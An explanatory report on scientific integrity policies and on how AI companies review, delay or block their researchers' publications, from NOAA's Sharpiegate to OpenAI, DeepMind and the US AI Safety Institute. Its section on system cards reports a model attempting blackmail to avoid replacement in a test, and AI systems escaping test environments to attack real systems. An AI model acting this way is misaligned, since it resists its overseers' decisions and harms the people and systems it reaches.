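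Holdren issued his memorandum in December 2010. It required agencies to let scientists speak to the press about their official work, after coordinating with their supervisor and the press office, and it barred press officers from asking or directing scientists to alter findings. These rules addressed complaints from NASA and NOAA scientists, although a press office could still use "coordination" to delay an interview. Each agency then wrote its own policy, and NOAA issued one in 2011.

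Both memoranda stated that they created no right that anyone could enforce in court. A scientist who thought an agency had broken its policy could complain only within the government. President Joe Biden ordered a review of the policies in January 2021 and told each agency to appoint a senior career employee as its scientific integrity official. The review led to the National Science and Technology Council's 2023 framework, which gave agencies a common definition of interference and a model policy to adapt. Many agencies, including NIST, issued new rules over the next two years, but these also depended on presidential instructions. Since the 2010s, Congress had considered bills to put scientific integrity policies into law, but it had passed none by the end of 2024.

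Typically, the scientific integrity official receives a complaint, decides whether it deserves an inquiry and arranges for someone to investigate. Another senior official makes the final decision. The sanctions are generally those of ordinary staff discipline, from a reprimand to dismissal, and the managers of the person at fault choose among them. This can work when a middle manager has rewritten a junior scientist's paper, but it is much less likely to work when the complaint is about the head of the agency, whose superiors are a cabinet secretary and the president.

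### NOAA's statement on Hurricane Dorian

NOAA had to apply its policy to its own acting head after Hurricane Dorian. On 1 September 2019, as the storm moved towards the south-eastern United States, President Donald Trump tweeted that Alabama was among the states that would "most likely be hit (much) harder than anticipated". After people in Alabama asked the National Weather Service, part of NOAA, about the danger, its Birmingham forecast office tweeted that the state would "NOT see any impacts". The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, found no evidence in its *Evaluation of NOAA's September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts* (2020) that the forecasters knew about the president's tweet.

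Trump later showed reporters a map on which someone had extended the storm's path into Alabama with a Sharpie marker, and the affair became known as "Sharpiegate". On 5 September Mick Mulvaney, the acting White House chief of staff, emailed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross to ask for the Birmingham tweet to be corrected, explained or both. In an unsigned statement the next day, NOAA pointed out that its forecasts had shown that tropical-storm-force winds could affect Alabama, and criticised the Birmingham office for speaking "in absolute terms that were inconsistent with probabilities from the best forecast products".

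Four people complained under NOAA's scientific integrity policy, including Craig McLean, the agency's acting chief scientist, and Jane Lubchenco, who had led NOAA under Obama. The scientific integrity officer gave the investigation to the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body that advises on how government is run. Its panel considered three allegations.

The panel dismissed the complaint that NOAA's leaders had wrongly restricted forecasters' contact with the press. The agency routinely sent media enquiries through its communications office during major storms, and the panel thought this was reasonable in an emergency. It upheld the other two complaints against Neil Jacobs, NOAA's acting administrator, and Julie Roberts, its communications director. They had issued a statement criticising the Birmingham forecasters' work without consulting the forecasters, and had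 done so under political pressure from the Commerce Department. The panel concluded that both had broken the policy "intentionally, knowingly, or in reckless disregard" of it.

Stephen Volz, the head of NOAA's satellite service, made the final decision in June 2020, nine months after the complaints. In *Final Decision on Allegations of Scientific Misconduct* (Volz, 2020), he accepted all three findings. His one disagreement with the communications office was over its argument that it had been shielding forecasters from aggressive reporters. He wrote that experts should be able to keep explaining the weather throughout an emergency.

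Jacobs disputed the findings. According to Thomas (2020), in *NOAA Leaders Clash Over Hurricane Dorian Scandal*, he argued that the policy covered the science behind a forecast but not a tweet or a press statement, and that nobody had suppressed or altered a scientific result. He had a point about probability, since the chance of storm-force winds in part of Alabama was small but not zero, and the inspector general did not rule on whether the statement was accurate. But the policy expressly covered press releases that refer to scientific work. Jacobs's written reply, which NOAA (2022) published, also quoted a summary of his interview in which he agreed that the Birmingham office had been right about the risk to the people of Alabama. If the office was right, nothing needed urgent correction five days later, when the storm was already making landfall in another state.

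The evidence also showed that Jacobs and Roberts had not wanted to issue the statement. They twice recommended removing the reference to Birmingham, a change Volz thought might have avoided the violation. Jacobs told the panel that after a 3 a.m. call, he thought it was implied that disobeying was "a fireable offense". But the policy applied only to NOAA's own staff and contractors, and the panel could not interview several of the people most involved. The inquiry therefore found against Jacobs and Roberts, who had resisted criticizing the forecasters before giving in, but could make no finding against the officials who had insisted on the criticism.

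The inspector general could examine the whole Commerce Department, and her investigation placed more of the responsibility there. It concluded that the department had led a flawed process and required NOAA to issue a statement that did not serve NOAA's interests. It also found that Ross and Mulvaney had approved the statement, and that a NOAA employee had deleted relevant text messages. WSLS's *Watchdog says govt blocking report on Trump hurricane flap* (2020) reports that she had released only a summary and complained that the government was holding up the full report. Two senators, one from each party, wrote to Ross to demand cooperation. The full report eventually came out.

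Nobody was punished under the integrity policy. The panel had recommended no penalty, and Volz's ten recommendations concerned training, clearer rules and better coordination. He wanted the Commerce Department to adopt its own integrity policy, covering its political leaders. McLean was disappointed. He had little sympathy for the argument that Jacobs had been under great stress, and wrote that integrity included "knowing when to say no" and being ready to leave. Both inquiries warned that the statement could discourage other forecasters from speaking plainly, but neither measured whether it did.

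Roberts had moved to another Commerce Department agency in December 2019. Trump had nominated Jacobs as NOAA's permanent head in January 2020, but the Senate did not vote on the nomination before Trump left office. Trump nominated him again in 2025. At his hearing that July, Jacobs told senators that he would handle a similar situation differently, according to Eos' *Sharpiegate scientist takes the helm at NOAA*. The Senate Commerce Committee voted 20 to 8 in his favour, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Nomination of Neil Jacobs to be NOAA Administrator*. In October 2025 the Senate confirmed him and more than 100 other nominees in a single vote, as The Hill's *'Sharpiegate' meteorologist confirmed as NOAA chief* reported.

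Jacobs's return shows that an official can break an integrity policy, at least recklessly, and still run the agency that wrote it. It does not prove that the Senate ignored the finding. *Neil Jacobs takes the helm at NOAA for second time* (Cusick, 2025) noted that people inside NOAA respected his scientific expertise, and senators could reasonably have preferred an atmospheric scientist to another candidate. The inquiry publicly established that the forecasters had done nothing wrong and identified who at NOAA had failed to consult them. It would probably not deter a future secretary or White House aide, because the policy could not be enforced against them.

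### Canada's right to speak

Canada's federal scientists got a firmer promise through their union. In November 2007, Environment Canada began requiring communications staff to coordinate every media interview with its scientists. Other departments adopted similar rules under Stephen Harper's Conservative government. Scientists who had answered reporters directly now had to wait for approval, often for days, and a press officer might sit in on the interview. Kristi Miller, a scientist at the fisheries department, published research on salmon in the journal *Science* but could not discuss it publicly. As at NASA, the restrictions applied mainly to what scientists told the public about papers they had already published.

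The Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), the largest union of government scientists, commissioned a survey in June 2013. The polling firm invited 15,398 members to take part and 4,069 did, a response rate of 26%. PIPSC's *The Big Chill* (2013) reported that 90% of respondents did not feel they could speak freely to the media. It also reported that 86% doubted they could publicly raise concerns about a harmful decision by their department without censure or retaliation, and that 37% said managers or press staff had stopped them from answering a question within their expertise in the previous five years.

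The 90% figure comes from a question about whether scientists could speak "freely and without constraints", which few employers would allow. Only 37% of respondents thought that government findings should always be public without restriction, and most accepted limits in some cases, such as national security. So the 90% includes both people who objected to serious interference and people who had only noticed that rules existed.

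The answers about specific events are better evidence. The union also reported that 24% had received requests from managers, political staff, businesses, campaigners or other departments to exclude or alter information for non-scientific reasons. For managers and political staff alone, the figure was 19%.

PIPSC gave a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, but this covers only chance, not the possibility that unhappy scientists were more likely to complete their union's survey. If 37% of all respondents had been stopped from answering a question, that would be about 1,500 people, or just under 10% of everyone invited. That is more than a few isolated disputes with the press office could explain, though it does not give the true rate across the government.

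Some pressure also left no documents. According to one respondent, instructions to send questions about delayed climate statistics to the media office were given orally because emails could become public under the access-to-information law. Global News' *Government scientists feel muzzled according to union survey* reported that the minister for science, Greg Rickford, responded to the survey by pointing to the government's record spending on science. That did not answer the complaint, since a government can fund research generously and still stop the researchers from talking about it.

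The information commissioner, Suzanne Legault, was still investigating the restrictions when a change of government eased them. Justin Trudeau's Liberals won the 2015 election, and that November he instructed his new science minister to ensure that scientists could "speak freely about their work", in a letter that PIPSC's *Defrosting Public Science* quotes. A later government could easily have withdrawn that instruction, so PIPSC bargained for the same right in its members' contracts and won it in agreements reached from late 2016. The agreements let scientists speak about science and their own research without being official spokespeople, as long as they respected the public service's code of ethics.

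The important difference from the American policies is that an independent adjudicator can settle a dispute. A Canadian scientist whose manager breaks a collective agreement can file a grievance with the union's support, and if the department rejects it, the adjudicator can decide. The clause does not require a department to publish an unfinished or rejected report, so it would help Miller more than the tester whose report is unpublished. It also did not quickly restore confidence. In the union's follow-up survey, about half of the scientists still did not feel free to speak to the media.

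### The dismissal of David Nutt

Britain's best-known dispute of this kind involved David Nutt, a professor of psychopharmacology and outside adviser who chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. The council advises ministers on how strictly the law should treat each drug. In January 2009 the government moved cannabis into a more serious legal category, against the council's advice. Nutt criticised the decision in a lecture later that year and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than several illegal drugs, including cannabis. After the lecture appeared as a paper in October, the home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him.

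Johnson argued that Nutt could not both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Ministers can reject advice, and an adviser who publicly attacks their decisions can make it hard to work together. But Nutt's ranking of harms was a scientific judgement in his own field, and his council existed to advise on the classifications he criticised. Several members of the council resigned in protest. Nutt kept his university post and continued to publish on drugs, which a salaried government scientist could not have counted on after being dismissed.

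The government responded in March 2010 with the *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*. Under these principles, scientific advisers should be free from political interference and free to publish and present their research. When ministers reject an advisory committee's advice, they should explain the decision publicly, particularly if it conflicts with the scientific evidence. Under the ministerial code, which sets their standards of conduct, ministers were to have regard to the principles.

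The principles did not settle the argument between Johnson and Nutt. Ministers and advisers were also both meant to avoid undermining mutual trust, and a minister could accuse an outspoken adviser of doing so. The principles gave a dismissed adviser no appeal to anyone outside the government, since the prime minister decides what happens to a minister who breaks the ministerial code. They apply only to independent advisers, while civil servants who do scientific work are subject to the civil service's own rules, under which they serve the government of the day. The principles would therefore not protect a tester employed by UK AISI.

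## How AI companies decide what their researchers may publish, 2020 to 2026

None of these protections for government scientists cover company researchers. Unless a law or contract requires publication, a company can withhold a study without telling anyone it exists. The best-known dispute over that power in AI research began at Google in late 2020.

### Google and the language-model paper

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, led Google's team on the ethics of AI together with Margaret Mitchell. She, Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote a paper about large language models, which produce text by predicting likely words from patterns in large amounts of existing writing. They argued that the models used a great deal of energy and picked up prejudice from training text too vast for anyone to check, and warned that readers would mistake fluent output for understanding. Google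 was already using such models in its search engine.

In November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google would not explain, she would work out a date for leaving. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, and also objected to an email in which she had criticised its record on diversity. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), which reprints a Reuters investigation, reports Gebru's claim that Google fired her and Google's claim that it accepted and sped up her resignation. This disagreement does not affect how to judge Google's treatment of the paper, because Google did not deny refusing to let its employees put their names to it.

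Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said that the paper dwelt on potential harms and ignored efforts to reduce them. He also told staff that the authors had asked for approval a day before the conference deadline, when the rules required two weeks. Both complaints may have been fair, but authors can usually add missing citations. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said publicly that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of their literature review. If his experience was typical, Google held Gebru's paper to a standard it did not apply to others. The conference's own reviewers accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021. By then Google had dismissed Mitchell too, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company.

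Reuters found that Google had tightened its general rules some months before the dispute. The company already checked papers for trade secrets. According to three employees, it added a "sensitive topics" review in June 2020, which asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing certain subjects. These included face analysis, race, gender, the oil industry, China, Covid-19 and any study of bias in Google's own services. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through this review.

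Reuters also described three papers that Google had asked authors to soften, and the cases differ considerably in seriousness. One paper was about recommendation systems, which choose what users of services such as YouTube see next. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. In a draft, the authors had raised concerns that these systems can promote disinformation and political polarisation. In the published version, they wrote that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and they removed every reference to Google products. This resembles Philip Cooney's edits to the federal climate reports, since the new text gives readers nearly the opposite message.

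The change to a paper on translation was smaller. A source told Reuters that the authors, at the reviewers' request, had toned down a reference to mistakes by Google Translate, but the published paper still shows that the researchers had to correct inaccurate translations.

"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" showed that a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Google let the researchers publish this result after they had exchanged more than 100 emails with reviewers, but they removed a passage on how such disclosures might infringe copyright or break European privacy law. Google's lawyers had an obvious reason to want the passage out, because an opponent in court could have quoted it as Google's own admission. One can also defend the cut on the same grounds as NIST's limits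 on policy opinions, since the researchers kept their finding. But the cut deprived readers of a useful warning, and publishers have since sued several AI companies over this kind of copying.

### Slower approval at Google DeepMind

In 2023 Google merged its Brain research group, where Gebru had worked, with DeepMind, its London-based laboratory. The new organisation concentrated on Gemini, the family of models that competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made publishing slower and harder. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to a summary of the report in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the new rules included a six-month embargo on certain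 papers and a requirement for several approvals.

Much of this was ordinary commercial secrecy. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI then built its own models on it, as Márquez points out in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. A company that has paid for the research behind its main rival's product will understandably want to avoid doing so again. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described companies in general as withholding research that they might once have shared.

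Some of the decisions the scientists described had little to do with protecting methods. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind held back unflattering comparisons of Gemini with competitors, and in some cases blocked papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems to avoid appearing "hostile". Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports the same two practices and names OpenAI as the competitor.

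A person close to DeepMind denied part of this to the Financial Times, saying the laboratory did publish papers on security flaws after giving the affected company time to fix them. Both accounts could be true if DeepMind publishes most such papers but blocked one or two. Outsiders cannot check, because the sources on both sides were anonymous and the papers are not public. DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it remained committed to publishing.

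The delays also affected careers, though nobody set out to punish researchers. Scientists get jobs largely because of what they have published, and one told the Financial Times that a ban on publishing was "a career killer". Some left for that reason. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff through public information. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, that ratio had fallen to about two to one.

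Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the fall coincided with the stricter publication rules. It also coincided with rivals' very large pay offers and Google's move from open-ended science towards products. The current and former staff who spoke to Nolan emphasised pay, morale and the company's position in the AI race. The figures don't show how much each of these factors may have contributed. About 14% of the people who left DeepMind in the year before the analysis went to OpenAI, where researchers had complained similarly about publication since 2024.

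### OpenAI's policy researchers and economists

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that summer that roughly 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most human work, and that only about 16 remained. He also complained that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish about the risks.

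Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI, gave a more measured account when he left that October after six years. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he thought important. He accepted that a company could reasonably impose some limits, and had helped to write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but "for me the constraints have become too much". He also left because he wanted to work on problems across the industry, and because he thought people were right to question policy ideas from researchers with a financial interest in them. His account is good evidence that review had become a burden even to someone who broadly supported it. It isn't evidence of suppression, because he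 did not accuse anyone of altering or blocking a particular finding.

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI broke up his team. Its economists moved under Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, the company's first chief economist. Within about a year, two people in economic research had left amid a dispute over what the group could publish.

In December 2025, Wired reported on OpenAI's handling of economic research, citing four unnamed sources, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. The sources said OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing work on the economic damage AI might do, such as lost jobs, and that at least two employees had quit over it. One was Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September. He wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that the team faced a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm",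 according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). An outside economist who had worked with OpenAI told Wired that the company was increasingly publishing research that flattered its own products.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in an internal message soon after Cunningham left. He wrote that he did not think the company should avoid hard subjects, but that because OpenAI was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world", it should build solutions as well as publish research on the problems. Rob Friedlander, a spokesman, told Wired that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits.

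Cunningham is a credible witness because he worked on the team and had published with it. METR, the AI testing organisation he joined afterwards, says on its staff page *Tom Cunningham* that he co-wrote OpenAI's research on how people use ChatGPT. But the sources described a change in attitude, and no account of the Wired report identifies a finished study that OpenAI blocked, so outsiders have nothing like the marked-up White House drafts to examine. Chatterji's reporting line gives the complaint some support. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* says that he reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and a former political adviser to President Clinton. An executive who manages the company's relations with governments has a reason to worry about how they will react to a study on job losses, whatever instructions he gives.

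OpenAI's economists have since published a substantial report on jobs, *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026). It sorted 921 occupations, which employ about 148 million people in the United States, by whether AI could do much of the work, whether the work still needed a human, and whether lower prices would create enough new demand to keep people employed.

| Category | Share of US jobs |
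|---|---|
| Higher risk of automation in the short term | 18% |
| Reorganisation, with a possible fall in employment | 24% |
| Possible growth because of AI | 12% |
| Less change in the short term | 46% |

The first two categories cover 42% of jobs, or about 62 million, compared with 12% that might grow. A company determined to hide bad news about employment would be unlikely to publish these figures. But Richmond stressed that the categories were not forecasts of job losses, and the report's main argument was that existing measures of how much work AI can do are too crude to predict disruption. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) presented the report as reassuring, as did Kollmeyer, a MarketWatch reporter who wrote that OpenAI was pushing back against gloomier forecasts.

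The method also has a weakness. Richmond asked GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's own models, to judge whether an occupation needed a human and how demand would respond to lower prices. Richmond could defend this as a rough first estimate, and some of the demand figures agree with earlier economic studies, but an independent team would probably have wanted a check by people with no connection to the product.

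OpenAI has used this research in its dealings with governments. Chatterji launched OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework for the EU* to coincide with a trip to Brussels to meet European policymakers. In OpenAI's *AI at Work, Spring 2026* (2026), the company's global affairs staff combined the American results with a survey and reported that workers in the riskier jobs were no more worried about losing them than most other workers were. This fits Cunningham's description of a team doing research and advocacy at once, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

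The choice of emphasis is easier to see in a later study of more than 800,000 messages to ChatGPT. OpenAI found that 43.5% of the messages about occupation-specific work concerned tasks from an occupation other than the user's, such as a salesperson doing an analyst's work. OpenAI presented this as an expansion of what people can do at work, though an analyst might read it as a warning about their own job.

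In June 2026 OpenAI also invited outside economists to study its data and produce "credible, independent evidence" (OpenAI, 2026). Each project gets a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to usage data under a confidentiality agreement. The suggested topics include the displacement of workers and the power of large firms. Under the call for proposals (OpenAI, 2026), researchers keep their independence in design and analysis, but must coordinate publication with the company to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". A reviewer can check the first three against a rule, but "appropriate context" could cover almost anything, including Dean's complaint about Gebru's paper. The call sets no time limit for the review and describes no appeal.

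Those terms were preliminary, and the final contracts may be better. The first group of researchers, whom OpenAI lists by name, includes established professors at Chicago, Columbia and Berkeley. These professors could complain publicly about an edit without losing their jobs, a protection that Cunningham did not have.

### Meta's research on young people

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has had the same argument about social media for longer, and leaks and lawsuits have exposed far more of its internal research. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave thousands of internal documents to the authorities and The Wall Street Journal. In one presentation, Meta's researchers concluded that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company, then called Facebook, replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems,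 and that on 11 of 12 subjects more of the struggling girls found Instagram helpful than harmful. The correction was reasonable, but the company made it only after the leak. If it had published the study with its methods, other scientists could have made the same correction.

In September 2025 two former researchers on Meta's virtual reality products, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. They alleged that after the leak Meta's lawyers had begun to screen, edit and sometimes veto studies of young users' safety. The two researchers and four other current and former employees had also given documents to Congress. According to the documents, lawyers advised researchers to involve them in sensitive work so that legal privilege might keep it confidential. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that strangers had sexually propositioned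 his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn said his manager had ordered the recording and written notes deleted.

Meta called this a false narrative built from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022, and that privacy law required it to delete data about children under 13 if it lacked a parent's consent. The law may well explain the deleted recording, but it would still have allowed the company to keep an anonymous note that the problem existed.

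Court filings that became public two months later described an earlier study, from 2020, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. A spokesman said the method was flawed, which is possible, since people who know they are taking a break from social media may expect to feel better. But most studies of this kind have that weakness, and researchers elsewhere publish them with a caveat.

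If the 2025 allegations are true, Meta responded to the leak by controlling research more strictly and at an earlier stage, when a lawyer can prevent a damaging record from being created. Google's sensitive topics review also began before the research did. AI companies have the same incentive as Meta, because a study showing that they knew of a danger would help anyone who sued them over it.

### What the companies' reasons can justify

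AI companies have good reasons to review research, and most of those reasons apply to methods. A new training technique can be very valuable, and competitors can copy it the same week they read about it. If DeepMind keeps such a technique secret for six months, rivals lose some help but can still work it out for themselves. If it withholds a comparison showing that Gemini is less safe than other models, customers choosing between them lose information they may not be able to get elsewhere. Trade secrecy justifies delaying publication of the technique but not of the comparison. When a paper contains both a method and a safety result, the company can publish, for example, how often its model leaks personal data without describing how it trained the model.

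Dangerous detail, such as the exact wording that gets past a model's safeguards, needs more care. Security researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. Google's own Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes it. The delay protects users while the maker works on a fix, and the deadline stops the maker from burying the report by never fixing the flaw. DeepMind could treat a weakness in ChatGPT the same way, and applying the same rule to every company would also address the worry about looking hostile.

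The distinction does not hold when the method itself creates the danger. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it suspected of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint from The Wall Street Journal, reports that the three had raised concerns inside the company about new designs that might make AI systems harder to understand or control. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of trouble. A design without readable reasoning would be a valuable trade secret, and the public would also have a strong interest in knowing about it.

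OpenAI said it had dismissed the researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers disputed this and said they had never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Without that explanation, nobody outside the company can judge whether they passed on a usable design or only a warning about one. In an open letter, they wrote that the company's statements had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could lead the remaining staff to censor themselves. OpenAI could reduce this problem, without revealing any design, by telling staff which facts about a model's safety they may discuss with outsiders.

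Kwon's argument that OpenAI should offer solutions is stronger than critics allowed. A company has a duty to fix the products it builds, and publishing a paper about a fault does not fulfill that duty. But the company can publish the finding while it works on the remedy. If findings have to wait for remedies, those about problems nobody knows how to solve will be delayed longest, and governments most need to hear about those problems. Large-scale job loss is a good example, since OpenAI has no power to enact most of the possible remedies, such as changes to taxes or unemployment insurance.

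Dean similarly demanded in 2020 that Gebru's paper discuss efforts to reduce the harms. Such demands are fair if the company also requires its favourable research to discuss possible harms. OpenAI's economics team also reported that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. An even-handed reviewer would have asked the team what employers might do with the saved time, including whether they might employ fewer people.

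### Bad news in the companies' own reports

AI companies do publish unfavourable results about their own models, mainly in system cards, the reports they release with new models to describe their tests and findings. Brundage's teams at OpenAI had helped start this practice. In its April 2025 system card for o3, OpenAI disclosed that the model gave false answers to 33% of a set of questions about people, roughly twice the rate of an earlier model, o1. A month later, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had often tried blackmail in an invented scenario where it learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the scenario, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

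Anthropic ran that test and published the percentage without any outsider forcing it to, and newspapers around the world repeated the figure. This is hard to reconcile with a general policy of hiding bad results. Companies have also reported real incidents. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, an article otherwise very critical of OpenAI, notes that Google, Meta and Anthropic all reported cases in 2026 where AI systems escaped from test environments and targeted real computer systems.

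Some of these disclosures damaged the companies less than others. Users would soon have noticed o3's false answers anyway. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet. A blackmail attempt in an invented office harmed nobody, and it may even have impressed some readers with the model's abilities. Findings about harm to actual customers or workers are more damaging to the companies because they invite lawsuits and regulation.

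OpenAI has published at least one finding of that kind. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI released the estimate after a family had sued it over a teenager's suicide, and together with results showing that its newest model handled such conversations better. Announcing the problem and the solution together is the approach Kwon recommended. The estimate gave the public important information, but it is unclear whether OpenAI would have published it if the new model had done no better.

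Disclosures can also be less useful when they come late. Fortune reported in April 2025 that Google had released its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model itself, and that an AI governance expert called the report "meager". People who used the model in the meantime did so without the report's results.

The unfavourable findings a company publishes cannot show what it withheld. Suppose two companies each publish ten unfavourable findings about a new model, but the first found only ten and the second found 40. Their system cards could look equally frank, and the second company's might even look franker if it chose more dramatic findings to publish.

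The companies' usual reply to critics also leaves out any studies they stopped. Dean cited more than 200 papers on responsible AI, Meta cited nearly 180 approved studies, and OpenAI cited its expanded economic research. All three claims could be accurate, and they show that the companies allowed a lot of work on sensitive subjects. To judge whether the companies treated welcome and unwelcome results alike, an outsider would also need to know how many studies they stopped and what those studies had found. Haugen's documents and the later lawsuits supplied part of that information for Meta. The public has only conflicting accounts, from mostly unnamed staff and their employers, of the papers that DeepMind reportedly blocked and the economic research that OpenAI reportedly discouraged.

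## The US AI Safety Institute from its founding to its renaming, 2023 to 2025

AI companies choose what to disclose about their models, but a government laboratory with access to them can run its own tests. In November 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was at an AI safety summit in Britain, her department announced in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) that NIST would host a new US AI Safety Institute. The institute was to evaluate the most advanced models, help develop standards for testing them and provide facilities where researchers could study new risks.

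### An institute without a statute

The department founded the institute to help carry out an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed earlier that week. An executive order tells federal agencies how to use powers they already have, and the next president can revoke it with a signature. Congress did not vote on the institute's creation. Two days after Donald Trump won his second term, the Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, warned in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024) that the department could change or abolish the institute as easily as it had created it. Leading AI developers also wanted Congress to authorise the institute, but it still had no statute in June 2026, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

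NIST's AI work had a firmer legal basis than the institute did. A law of January 2021 directs NIST to develop a framework for reducing the risks of AI and to support guidelines for testing AI systems for bias, and no president can cancel those duties by executive order. But the law predates the institute and does not require NIST to have such an institute, so an administration could close it and leave the work to other NIST staff.

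Congress did give the institute money. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* records two senators from each party welcoming $10 million in the 2024 budget. Senate Democrats announced the amount as "up to $10 million", which set a maximum but no minimum. Lawmakers used the same wording for 2026, when a statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research, of which "up to" $10 million was for the institute under its new name. This protected NIST's AI research in general, but the department could still meet the $55 million minimum while spending less than $10 million on the institute.

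The institute also needed the companies' consent to test their models. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in return, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements were voluntary, so a company that disliked a published result could refuse access to its next model. In November and December 2024 the institute published the results of tests it had run with its British counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

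In an October 2024 national security memorandum, Biden made the institute the government's main contact for companies that wanted their models tested. He told it to test at least two advanced models within 180 days and to report its findings to his national security adviser and to other agencies. The Center for AI Policy's list of the institute's tasks under the memorandum includes benchmarks and guidance for developers, but no duty to publish the test results.

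The table shows how each part of this arrangement fared under the new administration.

| Part of the arrangement | Legal or practical basis | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the AI order | Biden's executive order | Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| Name and tasks | Decisions by the Commerce Department | The new commerce secretary changed both in June 2025 |
| Staff | Federal employment, mostly on probation | NIST reportedly planned large cuts, then made much smaller ones |
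| Access to companies' models | Voluntary agreements | Testing with OpenAI continued |
| Budget | Annual spending decisions, with a ceiling of $10 million | Lawmakers kept the same ceiling for 2026 |
| NIST's general AI duties | The 2021 law | Unchanged |

### The first months of 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, Trump revoked the Biden order that the department had founded the institute to carry out. This did not abolish the institute, as Meyer noted in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (2025). But the institute soon had no permanent leader. Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, had left at the start of the year to run a private standards organisation. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in early February, a year after her appointment, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves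 Role* (2025). Neither departure is good evidence of pressure, since senior officials often leave when the presidency changes hands.

The administration left the institute's staff out of the US delegation to an AI summit in Paris that month, where Vice President JD Vance called for less regulation of AI. Days later Britain renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer work on bias or disinformation. Both governments were therefore moving away from work on social harms.

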